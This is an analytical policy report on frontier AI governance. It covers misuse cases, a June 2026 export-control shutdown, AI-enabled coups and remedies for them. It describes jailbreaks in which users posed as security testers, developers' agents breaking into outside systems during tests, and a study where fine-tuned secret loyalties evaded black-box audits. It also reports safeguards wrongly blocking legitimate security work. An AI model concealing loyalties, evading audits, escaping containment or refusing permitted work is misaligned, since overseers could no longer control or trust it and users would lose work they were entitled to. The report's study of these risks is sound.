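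Both instruments rely on the company's honesty, and employees may be the only people who know that it skipped a test or ignored a warning. Whistleblower protection forbids employers to punish staff who report such things, and it costs the state almost nothing. But ordinary protections often cover only reports of illegal conduct, and much dangerous conduct in AI development is legal, so the protection needs to cover reports of serious risks as well. Staff vetting addresses the danger that employees themselves may pose, and it overlaps with the insider-threat programmes that RAND recommends for guarding weights.

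The remaining measures concern customers. Monitoring usually begins with a classifier, a smaller program that reads requests and answers and blocks or flags suspicious ones. Investigators then look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or network addresses. This requires records, but some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps none of their content. Keeping records longer would help investigators but also expose more of what innocent customers write.

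Under a trusted-access scheme, a developer offers its models' most dangerous abilities only to customers it has checked. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected companies so that they could strengthen their defences first. Fable 5, the related model it released to the public in June, passes requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. OpenAI has a similar scheme for security researchers. RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for such tiers but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and how a rejected applicant can appeal. At present each company decides these matters itself. A small hospital or a foreign university could miss out on access because it is harder to check than a large American bank.

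### The laws so far

Legislators have mostly combined the two kinds of trigger. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models above its compute threshold. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help, as RUSI explains. The Act's voluntary code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the term. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found significant gaps in how both the Act and the code treat open-weight models.

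California's 2025 law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places more duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California generally allows. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028 for developers with revenue above $500 million.

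A revenue trigger differs slightly from the spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. A spending trigger would cover a company that raised billions from investors and kept its models for its own use, even if it had almost no revenue.

The only federal measure is the White House accord of September 2026, in which leading developers promised internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The accord can still be useful if it gives companies a common standard that Congress later adopts, but a developer under commercial pressure can ignore it when it matters most.

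### What monitoring has caught and missed

The best-documented case of misuse is an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

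The operators got past Claude's training by claiming to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences. They also divided the operation into small tasks that looked legitimate individually. Anthropic eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained. It spent the next ten days tracing the operation's extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and authorities.

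Monitoring stopped this operation, but only after some intrusions had succeeded. If the attackers had used an open model, no monitoring would have alerted the victims. Claude's errors also slowed the attackers, since it sometimes invented findings or claimed to have passwords that did not work. A more reliable model would give a developer less time to notice an attack.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, is more revealing because it includes many failures. Five of its cases concern research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and most of the work could equally serve medicine. Anthropic withheld the names of people, institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its judgement.

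In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. The investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026. The operator returned within days, and the platform then sent other companies' more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse.

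In the second case, the safeguards partly worked. A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Classifiers guarded Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used only the weakest ones, which Anthropic estimated gave mainly clerical help.

In the other three cases, the classifiers blocked little or nothing. In about an hour, a reseller's customer used Opus 5, a much more capable model, to draft a whole grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Two researchers worked on toxins mostly unobstructed. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and these two were experts working on new compounds with possible medical uses.

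A vaccine researcher and a weapons scientist may ask the same question, so no filter can tell them apart by reading requests more carefully. They differ in who they are, where they work and what they do with the answer. Anthropic concludes that trusted-access schemes are the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities. This conclusion suits a company that sells access to closed models, but the evidence for it consists largely of Anthropic's own failures, which it had no commercial reason to publicise.

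The same difficulty appears outside biology. In April 2026 a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. A weapons group in northern Yemen spread its work on guidance software over many sessions to hide its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and the group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

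Identity checks have limits too. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The requests appeared to come from a legitimate customer. Resellers cause a similar problem on a larger scale, because a single account may serve dozens of users unknown to the developer. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts.

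Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, repeated Anthropic's claim to have disrupted every operation it described. One platform returned within days, so its disruption was only temporary. The operator still loses time and money, which may be enough to stop criminals who have easier options, but a state that wants access will pay to replace the accounts.

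The number of bans is weak evidence of how well any of this works. Anthropic (2026) reported in July that it had banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year. In January, it had reported 1.45 million bans for the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026). The nearly eightfold increase could reflect more misuse, better detection or more fake accounts per offender.

Stronger safeguards on the best models seem to push people who want to misuse AI to other models. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse that Anthropic described involved Fable or Mythos models, although Fable had been available only since June. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to distil Fable's hacking skills, gave up and turned to another American company's top model. A law that required the same minimum safeguards from all large developers would make that move less rewarding, but it would not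 stop anyone from turning to an open model.

The companies currently set that minimum themselves. After the biology cases became public, Representative Greg Casar complained that the country was relying on AI companies to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction, according to Common Dreams.

### Whether criminals really prefer closed models

RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) observes that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. This could mean that closed models are more dangerous in practice, or that investigators see only what happens on them.

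Different detection rates alone could produce the pattern. Suppose that criminals used closed models in 1,000 serious cases and open models in another 1,000, and that closed developers noticed one in ten of their cases while the police discovered one in 200 of the others. The public record would show 100 cases with closed models and five with open ones. These rates are invented, but a large difference is plausible because only closed developers can watch their customers' requests.

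Criminals also have a reason to prefer closed models, which are generally more capable and don't require users to have their own hardware to run them. RUSI's commentary on access found that open models had come close to the leading models on some hacking tests, but that closed models were still better at the most difficult work. Some people use both. The covert biology platform tried Claude first and used other systems for requests that Claude would refuse, and a Chinese military researcher used Claude alongside a model running on his institution's own network.

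The record therefore shows that closed models are being misused despite monitoring, but it cannot show that open models are safer. A low count of open-model misuse is not reassuring when so few people are in a position to count it. RUSI wants the British government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open models before criminal use of those models becomes routine. Police could get a good deal of evidence from the computers they seize, without relying on developers' logs.

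### The eighteen-day shutdown

In June 2026 the American government tested how much control it had over a closed developer. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was available only to selected customers.

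Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that gave access to its hacking skills. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic objected that the technique worked only in one narrow case, that similar abilities could be drawn from other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

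Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans. According to Free Press Journal, the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably tell which users it covered. Developers usually know a customer's payment details and approximate location, but these do not establish nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that business customers had the same problem, because a foreign employee might reach the models indirectly through a sales tool or a programming environment.

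The directive's legal basis was probably a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often done this with chip sales to China, usually naming a few buyers, but it had never used the power as broadly as it did in the directive.

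Reactions to the order were mostly hostile. Ball called it "cartoonish" because the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, thought it would persuade Chinese-born researchers to leave American laboratories. Others had less sympathy for Anthropic. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, said a company that kept describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Some suspected the order was a reprisal, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over the military use of its models.

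The government partly relaxed the controls on Mythos on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that Anthropic had promised to address security risks in the models and to work with the government on standards for future ones. MeriTalk adds that the company strengthened its safeguards against hacking. Fable returned to general use, but Mythos went back only to vetted American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to a government request to offer GPT-5.6 Sol first to partners the administration approved.

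The episode supports part of the case for treating developers as gatekeepers. One letter took two models out of use worldwide within hours, which no government could do to K3. In response to the letter, a company that had called the concern a misunderstanding also promised better security.

However, the order failed as a way to keep a dangerous ability from particular people, because Anthropic could not tell who they were. Security teams that used the models for defence lost access along with everyone else. Attackers lost very little if Anthropic was right that rival models could do the same things.

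Lutnick said afterwards that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. No statute required such approval. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process. RUSI similarly contrasts the EU's published powers with the American scheme for testing models before release, which uses a classified threshold. The order also showed how much power an official can exercise over a developer without explaining himself, which is a separate danger if the official is the wrong person.

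### Break-ins during developers' own tests

The second test involved no customers. OpenAI's own agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also entered outside organisations' systems during tests.

These incidents are strong evidence for Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that the law should cover what a company does internally. Customer checks could not have prevented them, because the developers were running the models themselves. Testing before release would not have helped, because the harm occurred during the tests. Under such a law, an inspector could ask whether the test network was really isolated, who had authority to stop a run and how quickly anyone would notice an escape.

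They also count against leaving these matters to the companies' discretion. OpenAI and Anthropic have large safety teams and strong commercial reasons to avoid attacking strangers, yet their precautions failed. A regulator might have missed the same faults, but a duty to report near misses would have given other developers a chance to check their own test environments before they had a similar failure.

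Strict safeguards can block legitimate security work, as Hugging Face found during its investigation. Its staff tried to use advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, to reverse-engineer what the agents had done. The safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead, as CBS News reported. A trusted-access scheme could have helped, but only if Hugging Face had passed the checks beforehand, because a company cannot wait for a developer to verify its identity during a break-in.

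## The case that the danger lies with those already in control

Guarding weights and checking customers are enough only if the developer and the government use the models responsibly themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, argues that a company's leaders, a head of state or senior officers could use advanced AI to seize a country, even an established democracy. Perfect security against outsiders would not stop these people, because they already have the weights and the chips, and it might help them by keeping everyone else away from the best models.

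In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes power by using AI in place of the human supporters they would otherwise need. Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. It would be better than leading experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and able to control robots that replace soldiers. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to attempt a coup.

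### Why a coup takes so many people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon.

But plotters do not need most of the army. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers generally want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each unit acts on what it expects the others to do. Plotters may capture a radio station and announce that the army already supports them. Or they may gather the generals, declare that everyone present has agreed, and see whether anybody objects. If nobody does,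 the claim starts to become true. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest don't know that most of their colleagues oppose the coup.

Military coups are very rare in mature democracies. Davidson worries more about "executive coups", in which an elected leader gradually fills the courts and legislature with loyalists until nothing restrains him. His main example is Venezuela. Whoever takes power also needs cooperation afterwards, and Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back.

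### How AI could replace the supporters

Davidson and colleagues describe three risk factors. The simplest, which they call singular loyalty, is a workforce of AI systems that openly obey one leader. This could happen without a conspiracy. For example, an army could buy robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots follow his orders because he is the commander-in-chief. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. Some of the robots might then carry out an illegal order that a human soldier would refuse. Davidson told AXRP that current American law might allow the military to program robots to obey the president alone, although he thinks this would defeat the purpose of the Constitution.

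A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into a model, to serve the interests of one person or group. The model would appear to work for the ministry or army that bought it. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading developer is the person most likely to arrange this. In 2025 the executive would have needed a lot of help from engineers, any of whom might have talked, and Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. If AI systems take over the engineers' work, the executive could order them to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the one after that. The army might eventually buy one of these later models.

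The last risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people have capabilities far beyond anyone else's. Davidson and colleagues expect the rising cost of training to reduce the number of frontier developers, and they think a government might merge those that remain into one project. As evidence against this, they acknowledge that more organisations were training near-frontier models than before, and that followers could often match a frontier model a year or two later at much lower cost. Even a short lead could matter much more if AI began to automate AI research. Nobody has observed full automation, but Davidson's own estimate is a 40% chance that its first four months would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. A developer four months ahead would then have far more capable AI than its rivals.

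Access could also narrow within an AI company. Its researchers need the less restricted internal models for their work. As models become more dangerous, fewer employees may get access, but the chief executive could exempt himself. Once AI systems do the research, he might be the only person who still needs access.

All three risk factors appear in a fictional scenario that Davidson and colleagues set in 2030. The US government merges frontier development into one programme, Project Prometheus, and gives its director, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. After the project builds a system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He starts to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. His AI adviser, which nobody else can consult, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and each generation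 passes the loyalty to the next.

Outside testers find nothing, because the project is so far ahead of anyone who could check its work. The military then buys the project's drones, tanks and communication networks. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state, and the generals can't override his orders.

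Reeves never steals a model or buys a smuggled chip, so most of the controls discussed so far would not have affected him. But his coup depends on earlier decisions by other people, who created a single project, put him in charge of it, let him do without human researchers and bought systems for the whole army from him. Changing any of these decisions would have made the coup much harder.

### Searching for a secret loyalty

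The scenario also assumes that competent testers can miss a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* by fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to do so, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations that should have triggered it, but in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the trigger and 1% of similar conversations about a different politician.

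They then audited the models by reading their answers, without examining the weights. Their techniques included asking a model directly about its loyalties and writing the beginning of a confession for it to complete. Auditors who did not know which politician the model favoured found nothing, even when they knew what kind of conversation triggered the behaviour. When they knew the politician, the best technique reached 17%, on one model, and several still found nothing. Petri, an automated auditing program, could not reliably distinguish the altered models from unaltered ones unless it had both the politician's name and the trigger. Even then, the smallest unaltered model gave answers that seemed to favour the politician in 70% of its audits, so a suspicious answer was weak evidence by itself.

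An auditor could instead try many combinations of beneficiary and trigger. Testing 100 beneficiaries with 100 triggers, at 20 conversations per pair, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider even a moderately broad search too expensive. A large developer might be able to afford 200,000 conversations, but nobody can list every possible trigger.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed their harmful examples into ordinary conversations and had another AI model rate random samples of 100 for signs of trouble. When one example in eight was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were harmful. When one in 32 was harmful, one of the three with the worst rating was. These counts are small, and inspectors would have to look into the false alarms, but one real discovery would be enough to start an investigation. However, the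 inspectors must see the data the developer actually used, and other research suggests a skilled attacker could hide a loyalty in data that looks harmless.

The experiment is only a rough guide to what someone like Reeves could do. Davidson and colleagues fear a model that pursues its master's interests flexibly, whereas these models misbehaved in only one way, in one kind of conversation. A flexible loyalty would probably be harder to install. Teaching a model to respond to a fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000 training examples, while even this narrow loyalty took about 60,000. Lamerton and Roger also did not examine the models' internal workings. They cite work by Marks and colleagues in which researchers with access to a model's internals found a hidden objective that direct questions never revealed. An auditor should therefore have the weights and the training data, although this means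 sharing the very valuable weights with another party.

### The proposed remedies

Davidson and colleagues want rules on what a model may do for anyone, including the chief executive of the company that made it. The developer would write these rules into its public description of how the model should behave and into its government contracts. A model would have to obey the law and refuse to help anyone evade security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. These rules are hard to enforce because a safety researcher who plants a loyalty to test an audit, as Lamerton and Roger did, asks for the same help as a plotter. The developer could allow such work but keep records and compare them with the person's official duties, or it could require approval from several people.

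The law may also be unclear in a constitutional crisis, when two authorities may disagree about which orders are legal. A committee could settle such questions for the AI systems, but if every military robot deferred to it, the committee could stage a coup itself.

Checking a model for secret loyalties requires independent auditors with the skill and access to examine the model, its training data and the code behind it. Davidson and colleagues also propose that separate teams control different stages of development. After training, the developer would record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and store copies in several places. These measures have to bind the most senior executives, who can normally overrule security staff. A law or a government contract would therefore protect the public better than a company policy that executives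 can rewrite.

Governments could also buy critical AI systems from several suppliers. The underlying models must come from different developers, since drones from two manufacturers share the same hidden faults if they run the same model. Davidson and colleagues add that no single person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Junior officers might each control a small group of weapons, or several people might have to approve orders to a large group. The weapons should also have an off-switch that does not depend on the AI model.

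Buying military AI from several suppliers protects a country only if the loyal systems would resist the disloyal ones. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might succeed with a tenth of the military's AI systems if the rest did nothing in a crisis. A cautious designer might well program systems to do nothing when the chain of command is in doubt.

Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. They hope governments and companies will adopt them early, while no leader yet has a clear opportunity and each still has reason to fear the others.

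### Who should have access

These remedies conflict with parts of the case for securing weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which would also leave fewer people who might notice a plot. Publishing the weights would give the model to everyone, including criminals, but it would not make everyone equally powerful, because whoever has the most chips can run the most copies.

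Some security measures help against both theft and coups. Requiring two people to approve critical operations on the weights restrains a chief executive as well as a spy. The risk of theft depends mainly on how many people can copy the weights, whereas the risk of a coup depends on how many people can use the model and see what others do with it. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose sharing capabilities without sharing weights. Trusted outsiders would use the model through a service that records their requests, and who should have access would depend on the capability.

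| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, others later |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy | The public where possible, otherwise several independent parties |

This is more useful for watching the people in charge than for resisting them. Whoever runs the service can switch it off, as Anthropic did for two models within hours of a government letter in June 2026. A plotter would cut off his opponents when they most needed the model. Before that, auditors and legislators could use it to learn what the developer's systems can do and to look for signs of a plot.

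The outsiders also need to know that they are getting the same model as the insiders. Davidson and colleagues point out that a secretly loyal model could give its master full help and everyone else worse advice. A fingerprint can reveal changes to the stored file, but somebody still has to check that the service runs that file. Even with the same model, a parliamentary office with an account can't do as much as an executive who commands a data centre, because the executive has more computing power.

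Every trusted party adds some risk of a leak. An auditor's employee might misuse an account or collect the model's answers to train another model on them. But a few hundred auditors and officials are easier to watch than millions of customers, so the added risk seems modest compared with that of publishing the weights.

Independent developers offer stronger protection, because one developer's leaders cannot switch off another's model. Having more developers also gives thieves more targets. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single national project could have better security and less reason to rush, but they would avoid one unless other dangers made it necessary. Several well-guarded developers look like a better compromise than one project or unrestricted publication, provided they stay close enough in ability to check one another.

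### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 an AI developer and the American military, both of which proponents of this argument distrust, fought over control of the same model. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million to supply Claude to the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic's contracts had never included mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Fortune (2026) reported a wider restriction that also covered "lethal" or "kinetic" uses.

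The department wanted permission for any lawful use. It argued that a private supplier should not dictate how the military uses technology it has bought, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. A good democratic argument for this position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic.

Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions, but he didn't think the law limited surveillance enough. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but he objected to them mostly because current models are too unreliable. He also wanted proper oversight. Better models would remove the objection about reliability,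 but they would also make possible the reliable robots that a coup leader would need.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to drop the two limits, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. Amodei said the department had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act. He called these threats contradictory, because the department would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it. Anthropic complained that new contract language had "made virtually no progress" on either limit (Fortune, 2026).

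Anthropic refused, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth applied the supply-chain label, which required military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic warned this could cost it billions. Yet the Pentagon kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to Washington Post reporting cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

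The courts split over the designation. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, suspended it in March and blocked it permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond. The department could still choose another supplier, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department in a case about a different rule, which let it remove Claude and bar Claude from contractors' defence work, the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

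The judges also disagreed about the security risk. The government feared that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. Lin found that the company had no hidden access to models in national security systems, but the appeals court's majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. Nobody accused Anthropic of planning a coup, but the disagreement resembles the problem of secret loyalties because the department could not easily find out what the company had trained its model to refuse. An audit that both sides trusted would have helped to settle the matter.

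Relying on several suppliers protects the government from one developer's hidden restrictions, but the dispute shows that it also lets the government replace a developer that won't help with surveillance. A limit in one company's contract therefore protects the public only if every other capable supplier insists on the same limit or Congress makes it law.

### Objections to the coup argument

The argument assumes AI far more advanced than anything available when Davidson and colleagues wrote. They cite AI executives who expected human-level systems within about a decade, but also a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecasts ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that he expects AI to become good at political strategy later than at programming, because code is easier to check automatically than a political plan.

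Some paths to seizing power depend less on advanced technology than others. Reeves relies on superhuman AI at almost every step, whereas a president with an obedient robot army would not need a brilliant strategist. A leader who uses AI to watch his opponents needs no robots. That makes a gradual executive coup more plausible in the near term than a sudden coup by a company.

Existing checks are another reason for doubt. American soldiers are strongly committed to the Constitution, courts and legislatures can resist, and rivals may have AI of their own. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to seize a country. He attributes this partly to the need for soldiers and partly to competition between suppliers. The need for soldiers declines only as machines replace them, and competition weakens only as one developer pulls ahead, so the public should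 have some warning. But an executive coup proceeds through small steps that each have a plausible excuse, so people may recognise the warning too late.

History therefore supports the claim that coups need cooperation, but it cannot show how a largely automated state would behave. For now, this uncertainty is a good reason to adopt inexpensive precautions such as better audits, protection for whistleblowers and diverse military suppliers. It is a much weaker reason to publish a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, because that danger exists even without a robot army or an automated government.

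Davidson disagrees with part of that ranking. He told AXRP that AI-enabled coups matter more than terrorism with AI-designed pathogens, because far more people want power than want to kill everyone, and because a dictator with obedient machines might rule indefinitely. He added that he had not studied the comparison in depth. Even if he is right about the eventual stakes, the danger from terrorism could arrive sooner, because terrorists might get useful help from much less advanced systems.

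The only danger from AI he ranks higher is that AI systems might seize power for themselves. But he thinks additional work on coups would do more good, because fewer people study them. Researchers trying to prevent an AI takeover want systems that reliably do what people intend, and so does someone plotting a coup. If the systems only appeared obedient, the coup might still succeed, but they could then take power from the plotter.

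Audits for hidden goals would help whether a person planted the goal or it emerged by accident in training. A single national project is harder to judge. It might slow a reckless race and make it harder for an AI system to copy itself to outside computers, but it would also give one director the position Reeves had.

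## The case for preparing society instead of stopping the spread

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI could soon help terrorists release a new disease or cut off a city's power, and that one such attack might kill millions. But she expects any serious attempt to keep dangerous models from spreading to fail and to greatly restrict freedom. She would put most of the effort into defences that work no matter who has the technology.

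### Why a given ability gets cheaper

Toner separates two government aims that are easy to confuse: keeping track of the most capable models of the day, and stopping one particular ability from spreading, such as helping a novice to make smallpox in a garage. Keeping track of the top models is realistic, because the best model costs more to train every year and few organisations can afford it. Stopping an ability from spreading becomes harder every year, because the cost of matching a given level falls quickly once somebody has reached it.

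*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at that rate, an ability that first cost $100 million to produce would cost $1 million after four years and $100,000 after six. A regulator who began by watching a handful of companies would eventually have to watch small firms and hobbyists too. Toner therefore thinks that chip export controls can limit who builds the largest data centres, but are useless against somebody with eight chips in a basement.

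In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that relying on keeping models scarce is brittle. If weights leak, or somebody finds a much cheaper way to train a model, a country that has prepared nothing else has no other defence. They would put the main defences where an attack arrives. For example, email filters and browsers can check for the suspicious patterns and dangerous websites used in email fraud, and they work equally well if a person wrote the message.

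Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take decades to transform society. Many people doubt this, but the case for preparation does not depend on it. *AI is not normal technology* rejects their premise but says their policy conclusions may still be correct, because it is even more important not to slow down defenders if the technology is faster and stranger.

Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, warns that restrictions would have to keep tightening as models became cheaper. It compares them with the American government's failed attempt to limit encryption, during which the government even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Online banking now depends on encryption. The precedent is a good reason to distrust official alarm about new software, but encryption mostly protects people, so the comparison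 is weak for a model that could help to start a pandemic.

### The time to adapt

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread, or by predicting a dangerous capability sooner so that preparation starts earlier. Toner supports both. She sees value in developers keeping their newest models closed while open equivalents follow months or years later, and she praises companies for testing how much their models help people make biological weapons.

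In 2025 Toner thought the period had already begun for help with known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create them. It is less clear how long the period will last. Toner wrote that an ability that needs a world-class data centre can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, which would leave time to repair software but hardly enough to build a vaccine factory.

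### What preparation consists of

Bernardi and colleagues group preparations by when they interrupt an attack. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or more likely to be punished, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. They apply this scheme to attacks on infrastructure, but it fits the biological measures that Toner and others propose about equally well.

| Point of interruption | Biology | Computer security |
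|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials | Spotting intruders early, prosecuting them across borders |
| Defence | Protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, vaccines given in advance | Finding and fixing flaws, sharing warnings |
| Remedy | Detecting outbreaks, making new vaccines and treatments quickly | Backup power, practised repair plans, compensation |

Screening DNA orders is the most direct of the biological measures. Laboratories can buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A careful company first compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms, but many companies don't. In an MIT study that Amodei cites in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. A buyer needs only one supplier who doesn't check, so voluntary screening by most of the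 industry would achieve little. Kapoor and Narayanan would also ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in these checks before a terrorist does.

If an attacker gets past the checks, the most useful defences are those that do not depend on knowing which disease it is. Masks and other protective equipment work against an unidentified virus, provided somebody has stockpiled enough. Amodei also favours research on far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air. Toner wants antivirals that work against many viruses, a universal flu vaccine, and factories that can switch quickly to a new product.

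In computer security, preparation mostly means finding flaws before attackers do and getting the repairs installed. Developers can help by giving defenders new models early, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing. Kapoor and Narayanan call such programmes important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices also need help and often have nobody to do the work. Suppose a leading model finds a flaw in hospital software in April, and by October any criminal can find it with an open model. Six months may be plenty for the manufacturer to repair the flaw, but a hospital that updates its machines once a year could still be exposed.

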